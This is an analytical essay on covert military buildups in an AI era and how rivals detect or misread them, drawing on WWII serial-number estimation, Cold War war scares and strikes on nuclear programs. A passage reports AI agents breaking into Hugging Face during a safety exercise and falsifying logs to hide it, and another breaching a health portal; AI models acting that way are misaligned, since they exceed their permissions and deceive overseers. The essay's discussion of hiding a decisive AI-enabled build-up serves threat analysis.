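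Some suppliers may be in the rival's country. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which strong, compact motors need, so an American leader might have to order them from China. China could count the orders or refuse them. A Chinese leader would have more suppliers at home and would leave fewer customs records.

The factories would need new power lines, as data centers do. From above, a robot factory would look more like a warehouse than a data center does, because it doesn't need rows of large cooling units. Plants that handle explosives or rocket fuel are easier to recognize, because builders usually space the buildings far apart and put earth banks between them in case one explodes.

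Hiring leaves a record in job advertisements and increases the number of people who could reveal the work. Automation would reduce the number of factory workers, but not necessarily the number of soldiers who would have to learn to use the weapons.

The leader would eventually have to test what it had built, and many weapons can only be tested in the open. A full test of a missile interceptor requires launching a target missile, and foreign radars and infrared satellites monitor launches. AI might replace some tests with simulations, but Pimpale points out that even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to wait for people to run experiments. A leader that skipped the tests would be relying for its survival on weapons that had only worked in simulations.

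The signs of a buildup appear in an order that puts the rival at a disadvantage. The earliest signs, such as a purchase of machine tools, leave the most time to respond but have many innocent explanations. A test of an orbiting interceptor has few innocent explanations, but the factories may already be running by then.

### Counting tanks by their gearboxes

A rival that knows about a factory still needs to know how much it makes. In the Second World War, American analysts found a way to estimate German output without a source in any German plant. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the work began in London in early 1943 with markings from about 2,000 tires. The British had taken the tires from German aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps captured in North Africa. Each tire had a serial number and a two-letter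 code for its date. The codes were simple because the makers only wanted to keep customers from learning a tire's age. One company, Fulda, used the twelve letters of "Fulda Munster" for the twelve months.

The analysts then turned to tanks. Chassis numbers were hard to use because the Germans gave each manufacturer its own bands of numbers and often left the end of a band unused. Gearbox numbers were better because they ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank.

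The basic method works like this. Suppose a factory numbers its gearboxes from 1 upward, and the enemy captures k of them at random, the highest with the number m. The true total N is at least m and probably somewhat more. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains how much more by looking at the gaps. The k captured numbers divide the range from 1 to m into k gaps, counting the one below the smallest number. The gaps contain the m − k numbers that nobody has seen, so the average gap is (m − k) ÷ k. If the gap above the highest captured number is about average too, then

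N ≈ m + (m − k) ÷ k = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Suppose the captured gearboxes are numbered 31, 68, 104 and 140. The average gap is (140 − 4) ÷ 4, or 34, and adding it to the highest number gives an estimate of 174. With only four gearboxes, a typical error would be about 20%, but it shrinks quickly as the sample grows. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the same formula from the average value of the highest number in a sample. They also show that when the first number in the series is unknown, the estimate is s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where k is the number of gearboxes captured and s is the difference between their highest and lowest numbers.

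After the war, the Allies could compare the estimates of monthly tank production with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry:

| Month | Tanks made, according to the ministry | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from other Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate of German tank production for June 1940 was 39% too high, but the other estimate was eight times the actual figure. Serial numbers were also more accurate for tires. Analysts using them estimated 175,500 a month for early 1943, when the average for the year was 186,100 and Allied agencies using other methods believed the figure was 900,000 or more. Ruggles and Brodie blame the exaggerated tank figures on a myth of German invincibility that grew out of the victories in Poland and France.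 Reports from spies and prisoners couldn't correct it, because they were so numerous and contradictory that an analyst could find support for any number.

German security measures did little to stop Allied analysts from estimating tank production from factory markings. After 1940, tank makers had to replace their names with three-letter codes, but most kept their distinctive nameplates. Krupp's plant at Magdeburg merely filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code on them. Analysts also needed very few captured tanks. Shortly before D-Day they had two Panthers, and used the mold numbers on the wheels' rubber rims to work out how many molds the tire companies had. They concluded that Germany could make 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, when it actually made 276.

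The failures are at least as relevant to a covert build-up. The first estimate of V-2 rocket production was 670, but Germany had made 1,900. Most of the uncounted rockets were test rockets numbered in a separate series. Germany never fired these at England or Belgium, so the analysts had no fragments to examine. Estimates of assault gun production for 1942 were 71% too low because hardly anyone in the field had collected the guns' markings. The analysts overestimated production of the V-1 flying bomb. They counted components and estimated that Germany had built 18,000 in June and July 1944, but it had probably built no more than 6,000 because a shortage of sheet metal kept it from assembling the parts. A rival that counted a leader's orders for motors could similarly overestimate how many robots the leader had built.

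In peacetime, a rival would have no captured weapons to examine, but it could buy civilian robots. If it looked at 20 and the highest serial number was 950,000, it would estimate that the company had made about 997,500. This works only if the company numbers its robots in order, and many modern manufacturers may not. The estimate would also miss any robots that the company numbered separately and never sold, just as the V-2 estimate missed the test rockets.

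### Fifty-nine aircraft and 117 drones

The United States built one new weapon in secret and kept it secret for years. The Air Force decided in December 1978 to develop the F-117, an attack aircraft that radar could hardly detect, and it first flew in June 1981. According to *The Black Jet* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft took 31 months to build and stayed secret for eleven years. The Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988, five years after it was ready for combat. By then Lockheed had delivered 52 of the 59 that the Air Force ordered.

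The stealth jet flew at night from a remote base in Nevada, but the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* calls the secret "poorly kept", and one of the planes had crashed near Bakersfield, California, in 1986. When the Pentagon finally released a photograph, aviation experts thought it had chosen one that disguised the true proportions of the swept-back body, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). So for several years foreign governments probably knew that a stealth aircraft existed but not exactly what it looked like.

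Building only a small number of F-117s helped a great deal in keeping them secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-117 Nighthawk* lists 59 aircraft produced from 1982 to the summer of 1990, or about seven a year, which a single production line can manage without new suppliers or a new town. Three had crashed by the time the plane was announced. At the same rate, a fleet a hundred times as large would have had 300 crashes, many in places where the Air Force could not keep people away. In 1990 about 2,650 military personnel supported the planes, roughly 50 for each one. At that ratio, a fleet of 1,000 would need some 50,000.

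The Pentagon gave up the secret because it wanted to integrate the planes fully into operational plans, according to its spokesman (Los Angeles Times, 1988). A force that flies only at night and that most commanders have never heard of is hard to coordinate with other forces, and a decisive act with many kinds of weapons would depend on that coordination.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb involved even less equipment. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones smuggled into the country. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the attack used 117 drones and came one year, six months and nine days after planning began. Agents hid the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks carried as ordinary freight. The drivers reportedly did not know what was inside. Near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control. Ukraine claimed to have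 hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at up to 20, with about ten destroyed.

Ukraine had to hide only the plan and the delivery, because it was already openly making drones by the million for the war, and 117 more would not have stood out in any totals that Russian intelligence tracked. It kept the operation secret for eighteen months. At the illustrative rates, a secret has only about a 38% chance of lasting that long, but those rates were for a large covert project, and a few agents with a few trucks should be much harder to find. One success is not enough to tell how much harder, and Russia may have quietly stopped other attempts that never became public.

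The operation would be hard to repeat on a larger scale. If each truck had a 99% chance of reaching its position unnoticed, five trucks would all get there about 95% of the time, but 500 trucks would do so less than 1% of the time. Police who opened a single truck full of armed drones would know at once what it was for. The attack also left Russia's missile silos and submarines untouched. The raid was a great success, but a decisive act against a nuclear power would have to achieve far more, with much less room for failure.

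### Hiding behind a civilian robot industry

A leader might avoid most of these difficulties by not building any weapons until shortly before it acted. If robots became as common as cars, the orders for motors, the new factories and the power lines would all have a true civilian explanation. The leader could keep weapon designs ready and switch the factories over at the end.

A country with a large enough industry would need to convert only a small part of it. If it made ten million robots a year and used a tenth of that capacity for weapons of similar complexity, it would have 250,000 weapons after three months. Customers would receive somewhat fewer robots, which could happen for many reasons. At the illustrative rates, the conversion would have an 85% chance of staying hidden for three months. Soviet biological weapons planners similarly kept plants in reserve instead of stockpiling everything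 in advance.

How quickly factories could switch to making weapons depends on the weapon. Civilian drones already fly, and a small attack drone like those Ukraine used also needs an explosive charge and some software. An interceptor needs sensors, fuel and rocket motors that no household robot has. Buying the tools to make those parts early would create another sign that rivals could detect, but waiting would make the conversion slower. Someone would also have to make enough explosives, which robot factories don't produce.

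The German tire industry shows that conversion to military production can be visible even when the product hardly changes. When some companies switched from civilian to military tires in 1939, their output dropped so sharply that American analysts with a few years' worth of serial numbers could use the drop to date the tires. Production recovered only to well below its peacetime peak, because military tires were bigger and harder to make. AI-run factories might change over more smoothly. Still, a rival that bought robots regularly could notice a shortage without knowing the cause. It would have to decide within weeks whether to treat the shortage as a sign of military preparations, whereas the American analysts saw the drop in tire output only several years later.

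Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids, as a constellation of data centers. Rivals would see every launch, since nobody can hide a large satellite from radar for long, but they might not know what was inside. The 100,000 interceptors would weigh about 100,000 tonnes, so launching them on rockets that carried 100 tonnes each would take a thousand launches, or about ten a week for two years. If real data centers were going up at that rate anyway, rivals could not tell from the launches alone that some carried weapons. However, a real data center needs large solar panels and radiators, while most of an interceptor's weight is fuel, so a convincing disguise would add to the cost. An open missile defense program might be simpler, because the leader could admit to building interceptors and lie only about whether it meant to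 strike first.

However good the cover is, it hides only what the leader intends to do with its factories. Other governments can still see the factories, and a worried one may respond to what they could make. Even without evidence of a plan, it might expand its nuclear forces, keep more submarines at sea, or build its own robot industry. Pimpale recommends developing ways to inspect suspicious satellites and large constellations with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors could find a warhead in a satellite, but they would have much less to find in a robot factory before its conversion, because the machines would be exactly what the company said they were.

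## How preparations are misread: the Soviet war scare of 1983 and the Russian build-up of 2021 and 2022

A government that can see a rival's factories or troops but not its plans has to guess what the factories or troops are for, and it can overestimate or underestimate the threat. In the early 1980s, Soviet spies searched Western capitals for signs of a surprise nuclear attack that nobody was planning. In early 2022, several European governments could see a Russian army on Ukraine's borders but still doubted that it would invade.

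### Operation RYaN

In speeches published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, explained to his officers in 1981 why they had to watch for a Western first strike. This watch became Operation RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

Soviet leaders remembered June 1941, when Germany invaded after Stalin had dismissed many warnings. They also knew that NATO planned to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. If they waited for radar to detect the missiles, they would have almost no time to decide how to respond. The KGB therefore tried to detect the decision to attack, which it expected to come days before the launch.

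Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982, and, according to CrimeReads, KGB stations abroad soon heard that RYaN had become especially urgent. In February 1983 Moscow sent the London station a top-secret telegram with detailed instructions. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, calls the telegram the most comprehensive account of the operation. It became public because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, carried it out of the embassy in his pocket.

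KGB officers in London had to learn the routines of British officials and report any unusual behavior. They also had to watch how many lights were on in government buildings at night and what donor centers paid for blood, although British donors gave theirs for free, according to the Nuclear Museum. By November 1984 the list had grown into a catalogue, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, whose sections included political and military activity, the intelligence services and civil defense. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* counts 292 indicators in it, many of them about Washington offices and one about the White House parking lot.

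Most of these indicators make some sense individually, since officials preparing for war would work late and hospitals would need blood. But officials also work late on budgets, and with a list this long, some indicators will almost always appear for innocent reasons. If each of the 292 indicators had a 5% chance of appearing in a given month of peace, about 15 would appear in an average month.

The KGB also had a computer model that scored the balance of power. According to a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House on intelligence, the model combined about 40,000 military, economic and political measures into one number, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet experts thought their country was safe at 60 and hoped for 70, but by 1984 the model gave it 45. The score contained no information about American plans, but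 leaders who thought they were that far behind would find an American attack more plausible, and would be more likely to read the reports from London as signs of one.

Gordievsky later said that he and his colleagues in London didn't believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow had demanded them, and an officer who reported nothing would seem lazy or naive. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. Gordievsky wrote that the operation was at times farcical under the station's chief, who was often drunk.

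### Able Archer 83

By the fall of 1983, relations between the superpowers were very bad. In June, Andropov had warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about nuclear war through miscalculation, according to American notes published by the National Security Archive. On September 1, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Later that month, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

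NATO held its exercise Able Archer 83 from November 7 to 11. (Some accounts say it began on November 2, but Unredacted (2017) corrects that date using a US Air Force report.) Headquarters staff practiced the decisions and messages that would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, fighting in Yemen, Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway (Simon Miles, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, 2021). An exercise like this produces many of the signs of a real attack, because the staff are practicing for one.

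According to the advisory board's findings, summarized in The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, the Soviet Union responded by raising alert levels across its forces and suspending flights, and it ended the alert when the exercise ended. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the alert while it was under way. His commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert, and Perroots advised against it. The Conversation compares his decision with Petrov's. If he had advised the opposite, Soviet observers would have seen NATO forces moving to a real alert during an exercise they already distrusted.

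### How close was it?

The advisory board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and it criticized earlier assessments that had played down the scare. The government released the board's report in 2015 after a twelve-year effort by the National Security Archive (2015). The Archive has also published an official editorial note on how American views differed and changed. Some reports from 1983 and 1984 judged that Moscow did not expect a military confrontation soon, whatever its propaganda suggested.

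Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that there was no such crisis. He finds that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies observed Able Archer calmly. The date of the KGB catalogue, a year after the exercise, supports him. Torigian (2021) reviews the article in *Article Review 1024* and begins with other famous Cold War stories that are probably false, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations.

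Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a general Soviet fear of war with a fear that Able Archer was cover for an attack. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared war in general, including Andropov's warnings to Harriman. The National Security Archive's Soviet documents also indicate that such worries reached the Politburo and the General Staff that fall. There is much less evidence that anyone senior believed the exercise was cover for an attack, or considered striking first. Gordievsky knew what Moscow was asking for, but from London he could hardly know what the Politburo believed. Most of the East German and Soviet files that the Wilson Center describes date from 1984 onward and don't address Able Archer.

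The alert fits both accounts. A general who thought there was only a 2% chance of an attack would still want his aircraft ready, because keeping them on alert does little harm compared with losing them on the ground. So Miles could be right about what Soviet leaders believed, and the board could still be right that the situation was dangerous, since armed aircraft on alert make any later mistake worse.

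### An army in plain view

Russia massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. It then said they had completed an exercise and withdrew many of them, but left much of their equipment behind. The build-up resumed that fall. By mid-February 2022, American officials estimated the force in and around Ukraine at up to 190,000. Satellite companies published photographs of the camps, and ordinary Russians posted videos of trains loaded with tanks.

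Russia hid only the purpose and date of the build-up. Its officials said the deployments were exercises and dismissed Western warnings as hysteria, and on February 15, 2022, the defense ministry announced that some units were going home. Many of the soldiers who crossed the border on February 24 later said they too had believed it was an exercise.

The United States and Britain had intelligence about the plan itself and warned of an invasion for months, but France and Germany had doubts. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, played down the danger publicly, partly to prevent panic. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to bring monstrous losses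 and thought Russia had other options. The French were right about the losses but, like the American analysts before the Cuban missile crisis, wrongly assumed that the other side saw the danger too.

The massed troops alone could not show whether Russia meant to invade, because a government that only wants to frighten its neighbor into concessions also needs to mass an army. Other preparations were more informative. In late January 2022, Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border, which an invading army would need much more than a bluffing one. A Ukrainian deputy defense minister denied the report. The KGB had watched the blood supply in London for the same reason, but in 2022 the reported supplies were next to an army.

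The doubters had some good reasons. The spring build-up had ended without a war, which made the second one less alarming. Washington could not reveal its best sources, even to most allies, and many Europeans remembered its false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. American analysts knew the purpose of the Russian force but greatly overestimated its capability, and expected Kyiv to fall within days.

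### Weak evidence and enormous stakes

When a state arms to protect itself, it can make its neighbors less safe. They arm in response, and everyone may end up in more danger even though nobody wanted to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. NATO, for example, presented the Pershing II as an answer to new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, but Soviet leaders saw a weapon that could destroy their command posts before they could react. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive preparations look like defensive ones.

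Some probability makes the problem clearer. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival is preparing an attack. It then sees an indicator that appears in 80% of real preparations and 10% of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 such situations, 10 would be real and 990 innocent. The indicator would appear in 8 of the real ones and 99 of the innocent ones, so the chance that the rival is preparing an attack is now

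8 ÷ (8 + 99) ≈ 7%

If the government then sees another indicator, with the same rates but independent of the first, it would expect to see both in 6.4 of the real cases and 9.9 of the innocent ones. The chance rises to

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 9.9) ≈ 39%

An indicator that sounds convincing thus leaves the rival very probably innocent, but a few of them together can justify real alarm.

This works only if the indicators are independent and the government knows how often they appear in innocent cases. The KGB met neither condition. Late lights and a full parking lot could both come from the same budget meeting. KGB officers were also under pressure to find something, so they would have sent alarming reports in peacetime too. If that pressure raises the rate of such reports in innocent cases from 10% to 60%, two reports should raise the estimated danger from 1% to only about 2%, but a headquarters that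 still assumed 10% would raise it to 39%.

A government also has to decide how much probability is enough to act on. Let p be the chance that the rival is preparing an attack, L the loss if the attack happens, C the cost of striking first, and s the chance that the strike prevents the attack. If the only choices are to strike or do nothing, a strike looks worthwhile when p × s × L is greater than C, or

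p > C ÷ (s × L)

The table assumes that a strike costs 10 units and has a 50% chance of working.

| Feared loss | Strike looks worthwhile above | Sightings needed, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | Two |
| 1,000 | 2% | One |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | None |

In the middle row, a government would strike after one sighting, even though there was a 93% chance that its rival was innocent. In the last row, it would strike without any evidence. Being suspected of preparing a decisive act is so dangerous because a government that expects to lose its independence forever may consider that loss worse than almost any war.

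The formula omits several reasons for restraint. A government can usually wait for more evidence, strengthen its defenses or ask the rival for an explanation. A strike on a nuclear power might also cause losses far greater than 10 units. If it caused losses of 500 and had a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000, it would not be worthwhile even if the government were certain of the threat. States have struck suspected nuclear programs whose owners could not retaliate in kind, and MAIM's supporters hope that sabotage would be less damaging than war.

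### What would count as a warning in AI

Jervis's worst case describes AI fairly well, because a leader in AI that expected to win with one move would have a strong reason to go first, and its data centers would look the same whatever it intended. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 1% chance that a company is preparing such a move, then sees the company double its computing power. If this happens in nearly all real preparations and in 95% of innocent cases, the rival's estimate stays at about 1%.

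Secrecy can be much stronger evidence, as the missing fission papers were for Flyorov. If half of all leaders preparing a decisive act had a large hidden data center, compared with 2% of innocent ones, finding one would raise the estimate from 1% to about 20%. But if 20% of innocent leaders also hid sites, to guard against theft or sabotage, finding one would raise the estimate to only about 2.5%. A leader planning a decisive act would therefore benefit from a secretive industry, while an innocent leader would be safer in an open one, where its own openness would be stronger evidence of innocence.

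AI systems can also cause false alarms by accident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the target had been Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might have mistaken the breach for a covert attack by an American company with close ties to the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate.

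The Soviet alert ended when NATO's exercise did. An AI build-up has no such end date, so a worried rival might stay on alert for years. It would probably also use AI to look for indicators, and could monitor thousands of them, compared with the KGB's 292. Unless someone had measured how often each indicator appears in innocent cases, the rival would repeat RYaN's mistake on a larger scale.

### The US-China incident channel

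After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They match closely, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant in part to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

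EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a China specialist who spoke to VOA, thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

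Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its chip controls only days before. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of November 28, neither side had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even if it worked, the agreement would not rule out a decisive act, since a president could order one personally.

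UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said the next round of the US-China AI dialogue was confirmed for November 27. Neither government seems to have published results from that round.

A working channel could still help in an accident. A government that reported a runaway agent before the other side discovered it, and helped to stop it, would be doing something an attacker probably wouldn't do. But sharing the agent's logs might not convince the other side, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified theirs.

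The channel would be much less useful for addressing suspicions about a decisive act. The incidents these experts describe do not include building a data center, starting a large training run or moving researchers to a closed site, so a government would have no obvious duty to explain those activities. It could use the channel to deny having hostile plans, but a leader preparing a decisive act would do the same, as the Soviet ambassador did before the missiles reached Cuba.

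## What followed the discovery of secret nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran

A government that doesn't believe a rival's denials can attack the suspected program. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran to keep those countries from building their first nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that such attacks are relatively rare. Afterward, Iraq and Iran moved sensitive work out of sight, while Syria seems to have given up its program.

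### Osirak and the program that replaced it

Iraq's Osirak reactor was publicly known. France had sold it to Iraq, and international inspectors visited the site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. But its purpose was disputed. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and Israeli jets destroyed it on June 7, 1981, before it had started up.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the strike on Osirak triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha. The same article discusses political scientist Scott Silverstone's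 "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

Defenders of the strike reply that without it, Saddam might have had a bomb made with plutonium from Osirak when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. That depends on whether Iraq could have made the plutonium without anyone noticing. The reactor was poorly suited to the job, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. Saddam might still have started a secret program later for other reasons, so nobody can say by how many years the strike delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb. But outsiders clearly saw less of Iraq's work after the strike. The site that Israel feared had inspectors and French engineers before 1981, while Iraq did its most important work afterwards in places that inspectors didn't know about.

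### Missed until 1991, imagined in 2003

Iraq's main enrichment effort used electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply. The United States used this method at Oak Ridge during the Manhattan Project, then abandoned it after the war as wasteful and published much of the technology. Western analysts didn't expect anyone to revive it.

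The process needs a lot of electricity, so the plant at Tarmiya should have been easy to recognize. David Kay, who led some of the inspections after the Gulf War, explained that the plant had no fence because it stood inside a larger military zone, and that its power came through a buried cable from a substation several kilometers away.

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty. A defector told them about the magnets Iraq was using to enrich uranium, and that June they photographed some on trucks leaving a site at Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. They also learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had begun a crash effort to make one bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison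 and Herzog (2025) describe how the failure to detect Iraq's program led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

Twelve years later the United States made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs. Most agencies thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, partly because it was buying aluminum tubes that might serve as centrifuge parts. The State Department's analysts disagreed, and experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported no sign of a revived program. The United States invaded two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear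 program in 1991.

The first error contributed to the second, because analysts who had once put too much trust in inspections that found no violations now suspected that Iraq was hiding something. Iraq had also secretly destroyed much of its weapons material in 1991 and kept poor records, so it couldn't prove that the material was gone.

### A plain building in the Syrian desert

Syria kept its reactor's existence secret. It built the reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, and the design closely resembled the plutonium reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea. Builders hid its shape behind extra walls and a flat roof. Buried pipes brought water from the river, so there was no cooling tower. American analysts noticed the building in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was.

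In the spring of 2007, with Syria's reactor nearly finished, Israel gave the United States photographs of the interior. American agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and nobody designing a bomb. They were still suspicious of it, because it was badly suited to generating electricity and officials could not think of a good civilian use for it.

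President George W. Bush declined to bomb al-Kibar, and later wrote that he could not justify an attack without more confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Israel needed less proof, and its aircraft destroyed the reactor on September 6, 2007, about five months after it had shared the photographs.

Syria cleared away the ruins of the reactor, put up a new building and denied everything. Israel did not officially admit to bombing the reactor until 2018, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Nobody has shown that he tried to build another one. This is the strongest example in favor of a preventive strike, but Syria had depended on foreign help for a single facility, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

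### From Natanz into the mountains

An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. Iran says its work has always been peaceful. It continued enriching uranium, which many analysts regard as "hedging", a term Allison and Herzog take from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A hedging state builds its capability under a legal civilian program and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A large commercial AI company gives its government much the same option.

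American, British and French leaders announced in September 2009 that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Their intelligence agencies had watched the site for some time, and Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to supply a nuclear power station but enough to make material for bombs. President Obama said the plant's size did not fit a peaceful program. Iran replied that it needed a protected site because of threats to bomb its enrichment plant at Natanz.

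Stuxnet, a computer worm that a security firm in Belarus found in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. The worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and estimates of how long it delayed Iran's program range from a few months to about two years. It was discovered because it had spread beyond Natanz, and Iran could then clean its computers and replace the damaged centrifuges.

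In July 2020 an explosion, which Iran called sabotage, wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. That year Iran began tunneling into nearby Pickaxe Mountain and said it would make centrifuges there. Arab News' *Is Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* reports estimates that parts of the site lie 80 to 100 meters under granite, possibly beyond the reach of America's largest conventional bombs. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the threat of American and Israeli attacks is the reason for building underground.

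### What the strikes on Iran left

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*), but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the bombing nine days later. American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though Israel thought the danger was more urgent.

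The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be operating, but apparently did much less damage to the tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026) reports that the IAEA thought nearly half of this uranium was in those tunnels, and that shortly before the war the agency tracked a convoy taking what was probably a substantial amount from Fordow.

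Before the strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, according to Middle East Eye (2026). Afterwards they estimated up to a year, so the attacks added perhaps six to nine months to the time Iran would need once it decided to build one. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May that the estimate had not changed. The new attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that damage to Iran's air defenses still helped because it made nuclear sites harder to protect.

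In June, American officials described a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The following month, American analysts judged that strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026). By early December, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and President Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement (CBS News, *Live Updates*).

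The strikes also deprived the attackers of much of their knowledge about Iran's nuclear program. IAEA inspectors had been working in Iran almost every day before June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 they could not verify the location of the 440.9 kilograms or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Inspectors also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. The State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

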